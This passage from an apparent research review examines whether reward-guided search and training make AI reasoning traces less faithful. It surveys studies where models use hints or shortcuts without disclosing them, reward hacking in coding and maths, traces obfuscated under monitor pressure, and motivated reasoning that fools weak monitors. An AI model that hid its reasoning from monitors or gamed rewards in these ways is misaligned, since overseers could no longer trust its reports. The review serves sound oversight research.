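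Another experiment by Macar and colleagues resembles step-level search. They tried to discourage blackmail and whistleblowing by inserting sentences that expressed, for example, doubt or ethical concern. Some sentences were handwritten, some came from other models, and some came from the same model in other contexts. All three kinds had average effects close to zero. For the rest, the researchers sampled several next sentences from the model at the insertion point and chose one with the intended meaning. These resampled sentences had much larger effects, and some kinds eliminated the behaviour completely.

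The resampled sentences were also more likely to affect nearby text. In the blackmail scenario, 11 per cent of them had no visible effect on it, compared with 25 to 28 per cent of the others. Step-level search also chooses among the model's own continuations, so its selections probably steer the model more than older editing experiments would suggest. The main difference is that Macar and colleagues selected for a particular meaning, whereas a step scorer selects for correctness or promise.

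Models often recover when wrong or irrelevant text is inserted into their reasoning. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) took traces from nine open-weight models on problems that all nine had solved. They inserted wrong steps, invented facts, random characters, Wikipedia passages and the openings of unrelated traces. The models still reached the right answer in most cases, often after a remark such as "Wait, hold on". These expressions of doubt became more frequent right after the insertion and returned to their usual level within about five sentences.

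Longer distractions do more damage. Li and Goyal (2025), in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, interrupted each of 15 models with the first fifth of a trace it had written for another question. On problems that every model had solved in all eight unaided attempts, the models recovered 74.9 per cent of the time in mathematics and 59.1 per cent in coding. Stronger models weren't reliably better at recovering. The best at mathematics, AM-Thinking-32B, recovered only 33.4 per cent of the time, while the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B recovered 98.4 per cent. A search program chooses the whole prefix, not just one step, so the results for long insertions may be the better guide to search.

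A change in style can persist in a trace even when a change in fact does not. When von Recum and colleagues had another model paraphrase the whole prefix, the content stayed the same, but only 6.8 per cent of sentences expressed doubt, compared with 15.3 per cent in ordinary traces. The models then continued in this more assertive style, expressing doubt in 7.6 per cent of the sentences they wrote next. Paraphrasing also lowered accuracy more consistently than any other change, including the deliberate errors. Seven of the nine models wrote shorter traces afterwards, while the other two wrote much longer ones.

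This finding suggests that a scorer that gives higher scores to assertive steps could also make later text more assertive, even where the scores no longer determine which steps are kept. The model would then express fewer of the doubts that help it correct itself. However, the paraphrases came from a different model, whereas a search would select assertive steps that the model wrote itself. No one has tested whether these have the same effect.

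How much a prefix matters also depends on the task. In *Reasoning that Travels*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave weaker models growing portions of a stronger model's trace. On competition mathematics, when the weaker models had to answer immediately, 94.5 per cent of their first correct answers came only after the trace had stated the answer, so they were mostly copying it. When they could continue reasoning, 88.1 per cent came before the trace stated the answer, so they were building on the partial work. On a broad knowledge test, even models that had to answer immediately were often right before the trace gave the answer, because they could use what they already knew. On such questions, a selected prefix may appear to have produced an answer that the model would have given anyway.

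Where an answer appears also affects whether a model follows it. In *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), a small model followed a wrong answer in only 2 of 100 school-level word problems when the answer stood in a header before the question. On commonsense questions, it followed a wrong answer at the end of the reasoning 69 per cent of the time when it had written the reasoning itself, and 63 per cent when it hadn't. The last step that a search selects may therefore influence the answer more than all the others. This also makes editing experiments harder to interpret, because if changing the last step changes the answer, the model may have copied the answer from that step and ignored the reasoning before it.

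A prefix limits what can follow but does not determine it. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) reports that in failed traces by Qwen3-4B on competition problems, fresh continuations from early points often succeeded, but the success rate fell sharply at some point and stayed low. In *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), some failed traces could still reach the right answer from the last valid step before the error, while others kept failing. Once a search passes a point where the success rate drops sharply, the outcome is largely decided, and later steps may do little more than carry it out.

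### Would the model notice?

A model may not notice, and so may not comment on, a prefix it wouldn't normally have written. *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (Napa, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models on traces with inserted, deleted, paraphrased or replaced steps. Without a warning that someone might have changed the trace, the models detected changes no better than chance. With a warning, they usually did only slightly better, and they often missed the deletion of the entire second half of a trace. They were no better at detecting changes to their own traces than to those of other models.

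These results are compatible with the expressions of doubt that von Recum and colleagues observed. A model can react to a strange sentence without recognising that someone else put it there. Search gives it even less to react to, because the model wrote every step itself and discarded steps leave no gap in the text. Leading commercial models might do better, but Napa and colleagues couldn't test them because the developers don't let users supply part of the reasoning.

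A model can even invent a coherent but false explanation of where the content of its trace came from. In *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026), researchers planted the concept "antibiotic" in a model that had been asked for a haiku about a quark. Despite a warning about the true topic, the model wrote in its trace that the user had switched from quarks to antibiotics, and it produced the wrong haiku. Planting a concept is much more intrusive than choosing among a model's own sentences, though.

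### What the winning trace leaves out

A user receives an answer from a system made up of the model, the scorer and the search program. A trace can be faithful to the model's computation and still be a poor explanation of why the system gave that answer.

Suppose a question has two defensible answers, P and Q, and the model reaches P in 90 per cent of its unaided traces. The scorer gives higher scores to steps that lead to Q, so the search nearly always delivers Q. The delivered trace gives reasons for Q, and the model did rely on them within that trace. But the user received Q instead of P because of the scores, and the model couldn't have reported this in the trace because it never had access to them.

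Whether the trace is faithful in this case depends on which of the earlier definitions is used. If the model writes its answer after selection, the scorer affects the answer only through the trace. The scorer's preferences then add no information about the answer for someone who already has the question and the trace, so the trace passes a completeness test. It fails a disclosure test because it omits the scorer's decisive influence. Researchers could measure that influence as they measure the influence of a planted hint, by switching scorers and counting how often the delivered answer changes.

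Macar and colleagues studied a similar influence in hiring decisions by having Qwen3-8B assess identical résumés under names that suggested different ethnicities and genders. Traces almost never mention such biases. But the name affected which statements the model made, such as that a candidate was overqualified, and on average these differences accounted for 77.5 per cent of the name's effect on the decision. A step scorer also works entirely through the choice of statements.

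Traces generated without search also leave out alternatives, because the model draws each word at random from many possibilities and the reader sees only the words drawn. If leaving out alternatives made a trace unfaithful, no trace would be faithful. Search differs from random sampling because the scorer may consistently favour one kind of content over another.

The omission doesn't matter to a reader checking whether a proof is valid, but it does matter to one who wants to know how the model tends to behave. If three of four candidates for the first step in the ticket problem proposed copying the leaked answer key and the fourth began a calculation, the search might keep only the fourth. The trace would describe the calculation accurately, but the reader wouldn't learn that the model usually tried to copy the answer. Macar and colleagues argue that a single trace, even without selection,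 is not enough to interpret a model, because the model could have written many others. A selected trace is even less informative about the model's behavior because it isn't a random sample of what the model could have written.

### How selection could make traces more faithful

Selection might instead remove text that plays no part in reaching the answer. Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, define the potential of a prefix as the chance that the model reaches the correct answer from it, and estimate it from 128 completions. Depending on the model, the potential rose more or less steadily in only 15 to 45 per cent of correct traces on difficult competition problems. Other traces included detours that reduced the chance of success or long stretches without progress. In up to 20 per cent, the potential stayed near zero until the very end, which the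 researchers attribute mostly to lucky guesses.

They then built traces chunk by chunk, each time sampling several candidates and keeping the one with the highest potential. In the examples they show, nearly every part of the trace raised the chance of success, and one trace was short enough to print in full. An early step that changes the chance of success has a causal effect on the answer, so these traces should do better on tests of necessity than ordinary traces with long passages that barely change it.

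This selector used measured success, which requires knowing the correct answer. A learned scorer only approximates that measure and may reward a step that looks useful but does nothing. Even exact measurement doesn't distinguish reasoning from a shortcut. The selector would keep a step such as "The answer key gives 180", which reveals the leak to the reader, but it would keep a step equally often if it steered the model towards 180 just as well without revealing the leak.

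Causal importance is therefore not enough for faithfulness. Lewis-Lim and colleagues compared models' answers before and after they wrote a trace. Models trained on the traces of a stronger reasoning model changed their answer in 65 per cent of cases, compared with about 25 per cent for the other kinds of model. A search can probably steer models most when their answers depend this heavily on the trace. Some of these models also wrote traces that led them to a hinted answer without acknowledging the hint. With such a model, a search could make the written steps matter more to the answer while the disclosure rate falls.

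## What has been measured when traces are selected at inference time?

No study published by early December 2026 appears to have tested the faithfulness of traces chosen by a step scorer by planting hints in them or corrupting them. The closest evidence comes from whole responses. *Truthful or Fabricated?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2025) used a learned reward model to choose among complete responses and checked whether the chosen ones admitted using a forbidden clue. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (Mehta, 2026) measured faithfulness under majority voting, which uses no scorer. *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models* (Creswell and Shanahan, 2022) used a learned scorer to guide a search over steps, but the steps were designed so that they could hardly be unfaithful.

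Other work selects traces mainly to get better answers. *FACT-E* (Sun, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) favors traces whose steps follow from one another. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) cuts sampled solutions short, regenerates the rest of each one, and uses the results to weight votes on the answer.

| Study | What it selects | Selector | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ferreira and colleagues | Whole responses | Learned reward model | Use and acknowledgment of a clue |
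| Mehta | Final answers | Majority vote | Whether reasoning changed the answer |
| Creswell and Shanahan | Steps | Learned value function | Accuracy and quality of the trace |
| Sun and colleagues | Whole traces | Language model as judge | Accuracy and detection of flawed steps |
| *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* | Steps | Step scorer | Accuracy |

### A reward model and a forbidden clue

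Ferreira and colleagues gave an 8-billion-parameter model two tasks. In "Math Book", each algebra question came with three problems and solutions to two of them. One of these solutions was for the question itself, and the prompt included an instruction not to use the solutions. In "BiasQA", the model had to fill a gap in a sentence with a male or female pronoun. The clue was a profession, such as toolmaker, and the prompt included an instruction not to rely on gender stereotypes.

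To measure reliance on the clue, the researchers ran the same questions without it, replacing the solution with one to an unrelated problem and the profession with a neutral word such as "person". Another language model labelled whether each trace acknowledged the clue, and its labels matched human labels 95 per cent of the time in Math Book and 79 per cent in BiasQA.

The table compares a single response with the best of 16, chosen by the larger of two reward models. Both columns use the same model weights to generate responses.

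| | One response | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| **Math Book** | | |
| Correct, with the solution in the prompt | 75.2% | 93.6% |
| Correct, without it | 56.4% | 78.6% |
| Difference | 18.8 points | 15.0 points |
| Acknowledges using the solution | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| **BiasQA** | | |
| Stereotypical, with the profession in the prompt | 56.7% | 72.4% |
| Stereotypical, without it | 49.1% | 51.5% |
| Difference | 7.6 points | 20.9 points |
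| Acknowledges using a stereotype | 23.3% | 30.3% |

The researchers conclude that the reward model promotes deceptive responses, but the Math Book figures only weakly support this. Selection raised accuracy more without the solution than with it, so the measured reliance on the clue shrank. Acknowledgments were already very rare before selection, and they fell by about three responses out of 254, which is within the variation between runs.

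BiasQA gives clearer evidence that selection can increase reliance on a clue. After selection, stereotypical answers became much more common when the sentence named a profession, but hardly more common when it did not. Acknowledgments also rose. If nearly all of them accompanied stereotypical answers, the share of those answers that disclosed the stereotype was about 41 per cent before selection and 42 per cent afterwards. Users would then receive more undisclosed stereotyping only because stereotypical answers had become more common.

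The result varied with the model and the scorer. With a 3-billion-parameter model, selection raised stereotypical answers from 55.8 to 68.1 per cent while acknowledgments fell from 27.6 to 26.5 per cent, so disclosure fell relative to stereotypical answers. In Math Book, the same model's reliance on the solution grew from 11.8 to 17.5 points. When the smaller reward model chose among the 8-billion-parameter model's BiasQA responses, acknowledgments fell from 23.3 to 20.1 per cent.

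A separate test suggests why a scorer might remove admissions. A larger model wrote three responses to each of 200 algebra problems: one wrong, one correct that acknowledged the solution, and one correct that did not. The reward model gave lower scores to correct responses that admitted using the solution, but only when the prompt forbade its use. Without that instruction, it scored both kinds of correct response highly. The penalty seems to be for openly breaking an instruction, so a step scorer trained only on mathematical correctness might not apply it.

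Ferreira and colleagues also counted individual unfaithful responses, meaning those that matched the clue without acknowledging it when a response written without the clue did not match. This count rose steadily with the number of candidates, but the comparison exaggerates the effect because it sets the best of 16 responses against a random one written without the clue. Selection alone raises accuracy without the clue from 56.4 to 78.6 per cent, so the method would count even a model that never used the solutions as unfaithful on at least 22 per cent of the problems.

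A separate experiment used the same scores to train the model. Training widened the Math Book difference from 18.1 to 23.9 points when the model always wrote its most likely next word, whereas selection had narrowed it. Training with a scorer and selecting with it can therefore have opposite effects on reliance, even with the same model and task.

### Telling the scorer about the clue

A reward model can't penalise a hidden influence, so Ferreira and colleagues tried to reveal it. They compared each response with one that the model had written without the clue. If the answers differed, they added a sentence to the original response admitting that the model had used the clue, before scoring it. In a stricter version, they added the sentence only if the original answer matched the clue and the answer written without the clue did not.

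The stricter version lowered Math Book accuracy from 93.6 to 87.5 per cent and stereotypical BiasQA answers from 72.4 to 57.5 per cent. This removed 41 per cent of the difference between selection with and without the clue on Math Book, and 71 per cent on BiasQA. The simpler version removed only 9 and 32 per cent. Adding the admission to every response had little effect, so the admission alone does not explain the improvement.

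Part of the 41 per cent may still be an artefact. In Math Book, the stricter version can add the admission only to correct responses. If the model solves a problem without using the clue but happens to fail in the comparison run, the scorer penalises the correct response, and accuracy falls although reliance on the clue hasn't changed. This version also requires the correct answer, which a search normally doesn't have.

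The selected traces acknowledged the clue about as often as before, with the rate going from 1.7 to 1.8 per cent in Math Book and from 30.3 to 29.0 per cent in BiasQA. Only the scorer received the added admissions, so they could lead it to choose fewer responses that used the clue, but readers did not see them.

### Voting without a scorer

Mehta tested four commercial models on 100 school-level word problems. For each problem, a model wrote 1, 5 or 20 traces, and the most common answer was used. To measure faithfulness, Mehta also asked each model to answer without reasoning, and counted a trace as faithful if it led to a different answer from that one. The last column gives the share of traces counted as faithful.

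| Model | Accuracy with 1, 5 and 20 traces | "Faithful" traces with 1, 5 and 20 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 78%, 90%, 86% | 54%, 51%, 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78%, 74.3%, 74.3% | 27%, 89%, 66% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 98%, 99%, 98% | 44%, 48%, 54% |
| Gemini-3-flash | 81%, 86%, 83% | 26%, 21%, 22% |

Mehta concludes that sampling more traces affects models differently, and suggests that Claude "overthinks" easy problems. The measure can't support this, because it averages over every trace and not just those with the winning answer. The model writes each trace independently, from the same prompt and settings, and voting happens afterwards, so the average should be the same for 1, 5 or 20 traces, apart from chance.

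Claude's jump from 27 to 89 per cent probably reflects a problem with the data. An accuracy of 74.3 per cent is impossible on exactly 100 problems, which suggests that some responses were missing. A missing direct answer could count as different from the trace's answer and so make the trace look faithful. The reported uncertainty is also too small. For GPT-5.2 with one trace per problem, the 95 per cent interval is 50 to 58 per cent, but 100 yes-or-no results should give roughly 44 to 64 per cent.

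Measuring the effect of voting would require separate figures for the traces that gave the winning answer. In one of Mehta's examples, five traces give 72, 72, 62, 72 and 72. If the model also answers 72 without reasoning, only the trace that gave 62 counts as faithful, and the four that gave the winning answer do not. Voting could therefore lower this score by favouring answers the model can reach without reasoning. Even with separate figures, the score would show only whether the model needed the trace, not whether the trace was honest.

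### Steps that are faithful by construction

Creswell and Shanahan made traces faithful by restricting what the model can see at each step. Their system answers questions from a supplied list of facts. One example asks what would reduce air traffic congestion at a busy airport, and the list includes facts about runways and traffic. The system works as follows:

1. A selection model reads the question and the facts, then picks the facts to use. It can output only their labels, such as "sent 3", so it can't make up a fact.
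2. An inference model reads the picked facts but not the question, and writes a conclusion. The program adds this conclusion to the list of facts.
3. A third model checks whether the conclusion settles the question. If it does, the model chooses the answer option closest to the conclusion. Otherwise the system takes another step, and after a fixed number of steps it returns "Unknown".

A fourth model, the value function, estimates whether the latest step is correct. A beam search uses this estimate to choose which partial traces to keep. In the training data, a step counted as correct only if it was logically valid and lay on the shortest known route to the answer.

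In this system, the program always derives the answer from the last conclusion of the winning trace, so search can't separate the answer from the trace. If the leaked key from the ticket problem were among the facts, the system could use it only by citing it. A biased value function might lead the search to select a different argument, but the answer would still rest on that argument.

The guarantee has limits. The selection model reads the question, so it might pick facts that lead to an answer it already favours, and this would not show in the trace. The inference model might draw a conclusion that doesn't follow. The model that gives the final answer sees the options and could guess among them. Creswell and Shanahan did not compare faithfulness with and without search, so their evidence for faithfulness is the design itself.

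The system correctly answered 88.1 per cent of questions on a set of logic puzzles and 78.1 per cent of school science questions. It outperformed the alternatives tested, partly because of search. It needs a complete list of relevant facts, correct example traces for training, and four specialised models of 7 billion parameters. Every candidate step requires separate calls to the selection model, the inference model and the value function. A model that reasons in free text and draws on its own knowledge does not fit this structure.

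### Valid reasoning is not the same measure

Some studies check whether the selected reasoning is sound, which is closer to the question than accuracy but still does not establish where an answer came from. Sun and colleagues cut a trace at several points, have a language model write a flawed continuation from each, and ask the model whether it prefers the original or the flawed version. A trace scores well if the model usually prefers the original and also judges that the trace leads to the correct answer. Choosing traces by this score improved accuracy. They call the quality they measure "faithfulness", but they mean that the steps follow logically from one another.

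Answer accuracy alone can miss changes in the traces. *Rationale-Aware Answer Verification by Pairwise Self-Evaluation* (2024) improved scorers' ability to pick solutions with valid reasoning, but answer accuracy did not rise significantly. Zhang and colleagues found that step scorers often fail to penalize flawed reasoning that ends in a correct answer, so best-of-N tests overstate how well they judge steps. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) measured answer errors and trace errors separately, and recommended step-level feedback when the trace itself must be correct.

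In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) measured exactly how often correct answers came with invalid traces, without any selection among traces. They trained small models on artificial word problems for which a program can check every step. On the hardest problems, 31.6 per cent of correct answers had invalid traces. More than half of those traces had no errors of form or arithmetic but used the wrong quantities, so a scorer that checked only form and arithmetic would pass them. Another model, trained on traces from unrelated problems, correctly answered 82 per cent of problems of familiar difficulty but wrote no valid traces. The researchers note that these experiments do not measure faithfulness either.

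### What could distort a direct test

A direct test would ask a model the same hinted questions with and without step-level search, then compare how often the returned traces disclose the hint. Search also changes several other things, any of which could affect the result.

**Accuracy.** Correct traces may score higher on a faithfulness test than incorrect ones. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, calculated how much a score changes if researchers test only correct traces. Let C be 1 if the original answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and let A be 1 if the model passes the faithfulness test. The change is

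Cov(A, C) / P(C = 1),

where the covariance measures how far the two results go together. If they are unrelated, the change is zero.

Pan and Pan tested the formula on arithmetic problems made of linked operations. They changed one intermediate value and checked whether the model gave the right answer to the altered problem. GLM-5.3 passed in 50.7 per cent of all cases and in 58.1 per cent of those where it had solved the original problem. For three other models, the gap between these two rates was 1.6 to 6.0 points, and two of the three gaps could be due to chance. The models received each altered problem as a new task, so the test partly measured skill at arithmetic, but the formula holds for any pass-or-fail test.

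The same reasoning applies to a search that raises accuracy without removing every wrong answer. GLM-5.3's figures imply a pass rate of about 42.8 per cent when its original answer was wrong. If a search raised its accuracy from 51.5 to 70 per cent without changing the pass rate for either correct or wrong original answers, the overall pass rate would rise from 50.7 to 53.5 per cent, and the traces would seem more faithful only because more of the answers were correct.

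A hint test calculates the disclosure rate only from traces that follow the hint, and search changes which traces those are. A scorer that favours correct answers will tend to keep traces that follow a correct hint, as in Math Book, and discard those that follow a wrong one. Suppose a model follows a wrong hint on 60 easy questions and 40 hard ones, and discloses it 80 per cent of the time on the easy questions and 20 per cent on the hard ones. Its overall disclosure rate is 56 per cent. If search then leads the model to solve 50 of the easy questions without using the hint and changes nothing else, the overall rate falls to 32 per cent, even though the rate for each type of question is the same and the number of undisclosed uses of the hint has fallen from 44 to 34. Researchers would therefore need to report disclosed and undisclosed uses of the hint as shares of all questions, as well as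 the disclosure rate.

A longer trace has more opportunities to mention a hint. If each step had an independent 5 per cent chance of mentioning it, 40 per cent of ten-step traces and 79 per cent of thirty-step traces would do so. This complicates the comparison in the research note *Inference-Time-Compute* between models trained for long reasoning and ordinary ones. The reasoning models disclosed a professor's opinion about half the time, against 13 per cent for the best ordinary model, but their traces were often two to five times as long. The researchers therefore also checked how often models cited hints that had not changed their answers, and the reasoning models still did better. Search could distort results in the other direction, since Cinquin and colleagues found that tree search produced shorter solutions than best-of-N.

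Search may favour wording that a judge finds easier or harder to recognise as disclosure. Young found that disclosure rates already vary widely with the judging method.

After corrupting a step, researchers can let the model finish the trace alone, which tests its use of the selected prefix, or let the search continue, which tests the whole system. If the search continues, the scorer may discard every continuation that follows the error. The answer then stays the same, and the model appears to have ignored its written reasoning even if most of its continuations relied on the corrupted step.

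Researchers could check such a set-up by replacing the scores with random numbers. Choosing randomly among the model's own continuations leaves the distribution of traces unchanged, so disclosure should be the same as in traces generated without guidance, apart from chance variation. A clear difference would suggest a fault in the procedure, such as the missing responses that probably affected Mehta's results.

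## What does evidence from training add?

Researchers know more about how training changes reasoning traces than about how reward-guided search does. Developers train most reasoning models with reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights to make highly rated text more likely. These changes stay in the model, so researchers can save copies during training and run the same tests on each. With search, they must repeat the tests for every combination of model, scorer and settings.

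Results from training apply only partly to search, because search is very unlikely to produce a step that the model almost never writes. Best-of-4 can make a particular trace at most four times as likely, and greedy selection among four candidates has the same limit for a particular step. A step with a probability of one in a million therefore stays below four in a million, however highly it scores. The increases multiply across steps, so over ten steps greedy selection can assemble a trace that the model would hardly ever write in full, but only from steps that it writes fairly often.

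Training removes this limit because each round starts from the model that the last round produced. Suppose a developer applies best-of-4, trains the model until it reproduces the selected text exactly, and repeats the process. A step can become at most 4 times as likely after one round, 16 times after two, and about a million times after ten, which could make the one-in-a-million step common. Training can also change text that no one rated, because the same weights produce everything the model writes.

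Training a model against a monitor of its reasoning can teach it to conceal what the monitor is meant to detect. A search guided by the same scores would also favour traces that conceal it, but only if the model already generates them.

### A penalty applied to the reasoning by mistake

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent, while features of the solutions that indicate shortcuts became 26 per cent more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. These figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's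 Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

If the 26 per cent increase reflects the number of shortcuts, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. On that basis, unmentioned shortcuts rose from about 11 to 46, while acknowledged ones fell from 89 to 80. A developer who tracked only the vocabulary would have concluded that shortcuts had fallen by more than half.

Google compared this with a similar run in which the penalty was computed without the reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, so the penalty on the reasoning probably caused the drop. The evidence is only one small run and one comparison, so the size of the effect may differ in other models.

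The earlier formula for disclosure under selection shows roughly how strongly a search would have to favour unmentioned shortcuts over acknowledged ones to match this result. The disclosure rate fell from 88.8 to 63.6 per cent, which multiplies the odds of disclosure by 0.22. A search would have the same effect if acknowledged shortcuts survived 22 per cent as often as unmentioned ones. Over ten rounds of selection, they would need to survive only 14 per cent less often in each round. Whether step scorers have a preference this large is unknown.

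### Rewards that ignore the trace

One proposed safeguard is to penalise bad outputs and leave the trace out of the reward. Drori and colleagues (2026), in *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, found that this can still make traces less informative, in two ways:

- **Generalisation.** A model that learns to write safe-looking outputs may also start to write safe-looking traces.
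- **Reinforcement through the output.** The model writes its output as a continuation of the trace, so a safe-looking trace makes a safe-looking output more likely. When the output earns a reward, training reinforces the trace that led to it.

In one experiment, a 4-billion-parameter model could reliably get the right answer only by using a hint in the question, and it lost reward if its output mentioned the hint. The model kept using the hint, but its traces mentioned it much less often.

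Search has no counterpart to generalisation in training, because the weights stay fixed. But a search that ranks only outputs can still change which traces users receive. Suppose half of a model's traces mention a hint, and the output also mentions it in 60 per cent of those cases and 10 per cent of the others. A program then discards every output that mentions the hint, without checking the traces. Of every 100 responses, it keeps 20 whose traces mention the hint and 45 whose traces don't. The share of traces mentioning the hint therefore falls from 50 per cent to 31 per cent among the responses users receive.

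Traces can also become less informative when the reward depends only on task success. Anwar and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models in three settings that each allowed a shortcut. In coding, the reward depended on two visible tests, so a program could hard-code the expected results. In mathematics, any negative number earned the same reward as the correct answer. In the third, the model translated theorems into the formal language Lean, and the reward required only that the translation compile, so an empty statement could pass.

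With this reward alone, a monitor that read the traces became much less accurate in mathematics and formalisation. The models wrote plausible reasoning, often with correct intermediate steps, and then gave an answer that used the shortcut. When the researchers also rewarded traces that the monitor judged honest, the monitor's accuracy fell further in all three settings.

They then had a language model rate the final traces from 0 to 4 for legibility (how easily a person can follow them) and coverage (how completely they set out the reasoning behind the answer). Legibility was between 3.95 and 4.00 in every case below. The table gives coverage.

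| Reward | Coding | Mathematics | Formalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 0.81 | 2.13 | 0.98 |
| Task and monitor's approval | 1.67 | 3.27 | 0.97 |

After training for the monitor's approval, traces in coding and mathematics looked more complete, but the monitor was worse at detecting shortcuts. A step scorer that rewards clear and complete-looking steps could also favor traces whose shortcuts are harder to detect.

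Anwar and colleagues deliberately encouraged shortcuts, so ordinary training may have weaker effects. They first trained the coding model on examples of hard-coding, mentioned the negative numbers in the mathematics prompt, and kept only very hard problems. Their information measure, I(O;Z|X), had mixed success as a warning sign. When they rewarded models for gaining the monitor's approval, the measure fell along with the monitor's accuracy in coding and mathematics (rank correlations of 0.93 and 0.87), but the correlation in formalisation was −0.1. Adding the measure to the reward largely preserved the monitor's accuracy. *Learning to Be Monitored* develops other training methods with the same aim.

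Models also differ in whether they announce a shortcut. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports on two large open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, trained on many coding tasks that allowed cheating. Both learned to cheat reliably, but GPT-OSS usually wrote something like "let's cheat" first, while Kimi did not.

### Arguing for a trained preference

Training can also make the reasoning one-sided. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) rewarded an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for one kind of choice, such as taking immediate payoffs, and then gave it written principles that required the opposite, such as favouring long-term benefit. As training went on, the model broke the principles more often, and its traces increasingly argued for the choice it had learned to make. In one trace, it chose the immediate payoff and played down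 the larger, later one, reasoning that it might not need it in a year.

Howe and Carroll call this motivated reasoning and distinguish it from unfaithfulness. A trace can accurately record how a model reached its answer even if the reasoning was biased towards that answer throughout. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to rate the traces on a five-point scale. One of the researchers rated 50 traces by hand, and 46 of those ratings were within one point of Gemini's.

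They then tested the untrained Llama model as a monitor. It correctly reported a violation in some responses when given only the principles and the final answer, but approved the same responses when it could also read the trace. The number of such responses grew with training. In the earlier theory, a trace can never make an ideal monitor less accurate, but this small monitor did worse on these cases because it accepted the trace's arguments. When Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was the monitor, the trace misled it in at most 2 of about 60 cases, and that number did not grow with training.

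The experiments have several limitations. Howe and Carroll ran each one once, on about 60 test questions, and rewarded the conflicting preference on every training example. In four of the five settings, they also prompted the model to state its preferred answer before considering the principles, which encourages it to justify that answer afterward. Without that instruction, motivated reasoning usually still increased, but less steadily.

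Search can also produce one-sided arguments, as in the earlier example of answers P and Q, but the bias disappears when the scorer is switched off. A model trained this way produces arguments for its learned preference even without a scorer.

### When training makes traces easier to monitor

Training on checkable answers doesn't always make traces less informative. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* trained two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, rewarding only task success and format. It measured monitorability mainly with planted hints and the g-mean² score. The table gives the average gain across both models for each type of training data.

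| Training data | Best gain in the first 300 steps | Further gain by step 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All subjects | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| All except instruction following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

Most of the improvement in monitorability came early, although taking the best result from the first 300 steps somewhat exaggerates the early gain if the scores fluctuate. Greater ability does not fully explain the improvement, because training on instruction following produced some of the largest gains but made the smaller model considerably worse at other tasks. When the smaller model was trained on mathematics, its average monitorability reached 0.39 with easy problems but only 0.21 with hard ones. Allowing longer responses during training lowered average monitorability from 0.36 to 0.29.

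The researchers link the gains mainly to less varied responses and more attention to the prompt. Attention from the answer back to the trace tended to be lower in the more monitorable models. Because a planted hint is part of the prompt, a model that attends more to the prompt may mention the hint more often without relying more on its written reasoning. They therefore also changed the end of the trace and checked whether the answer changed to match. For Qwen3-4B, the two measures agreed well on most tasks, which suggests that the improvement was real. Agreement was weaker for the smaller model.

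Search also makes traces less varied, so it might make them easier to monitor in the same way. But the rewards in this study did not depend on the wording of the reasoning, whereas a step scorer rates the text of each step. The effect of search on monitorability would therefore depend on whether the wording that scores well also includes the information a monitor needs.

A less favourable result comes from Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*. They trained ordinary instruction-following models on 40 reasoning tasks, again rewarding only the answer. To measure how much the answer depends on the trace, they cut the trace after each token and calculated

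CIR = (1/T) × Σ JS(pₖ, p_T).

Here pₖ is the probability of the model's final answer after the first *k* of the trace's *T* tokens, and p_T is the probability after the whole trace. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart the two probabilities are. If the model gives the answer a probability of 0.9 throughout, the score is 0. If the probability is 0.1 for the first half of the trace and 0.9 for the second, the score is about 0.18 out of a maximum of 0.69, using natural logarithms.

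They also tested whether a reader could recover the answer from the trace. They deleted the answer from the trace, then had another model work it out twice, once from the trace alone and once from the trace and the question. The trace passed if the two results matched.

In the main experiment, with a 3-billion-parameter model, the model's answers came to depend less on its traces in 19 of the 40 tasks, and the traces became less sufficient for a reader in 17. At the end of training, 18 tasks had a CIR below 0.1. On tasks where both measures ended low, a model trained to answer without a trace did about as well. Both measures improved reliably only on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 points. A little supervised training beforehand, or extra rewards for the two properties, improved the results.

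These findings are compatible with the gains reported in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*. That study started from models that wrote long traces and mainly tested whether those traces revealed a hint. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues started from models not trained to write long traces and tested whether the trace affected the answer. When it does not, a search can choose a better-looking trace without changing how the model reached its answer.

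### Training on traces that a search selected

Developers can also train a model on selected traces. In expert iteration, they sample many traces from a model, train the same model on the best ones and repeat. In distillation, they train a student model, usually a smaller one, on the traces of a teacher model. Howe and Carroll used a related procedure. In each of ten rounds, their model wrote 16 responses to every question, and they trained it towards the highest-scoring one and away from the lowest.

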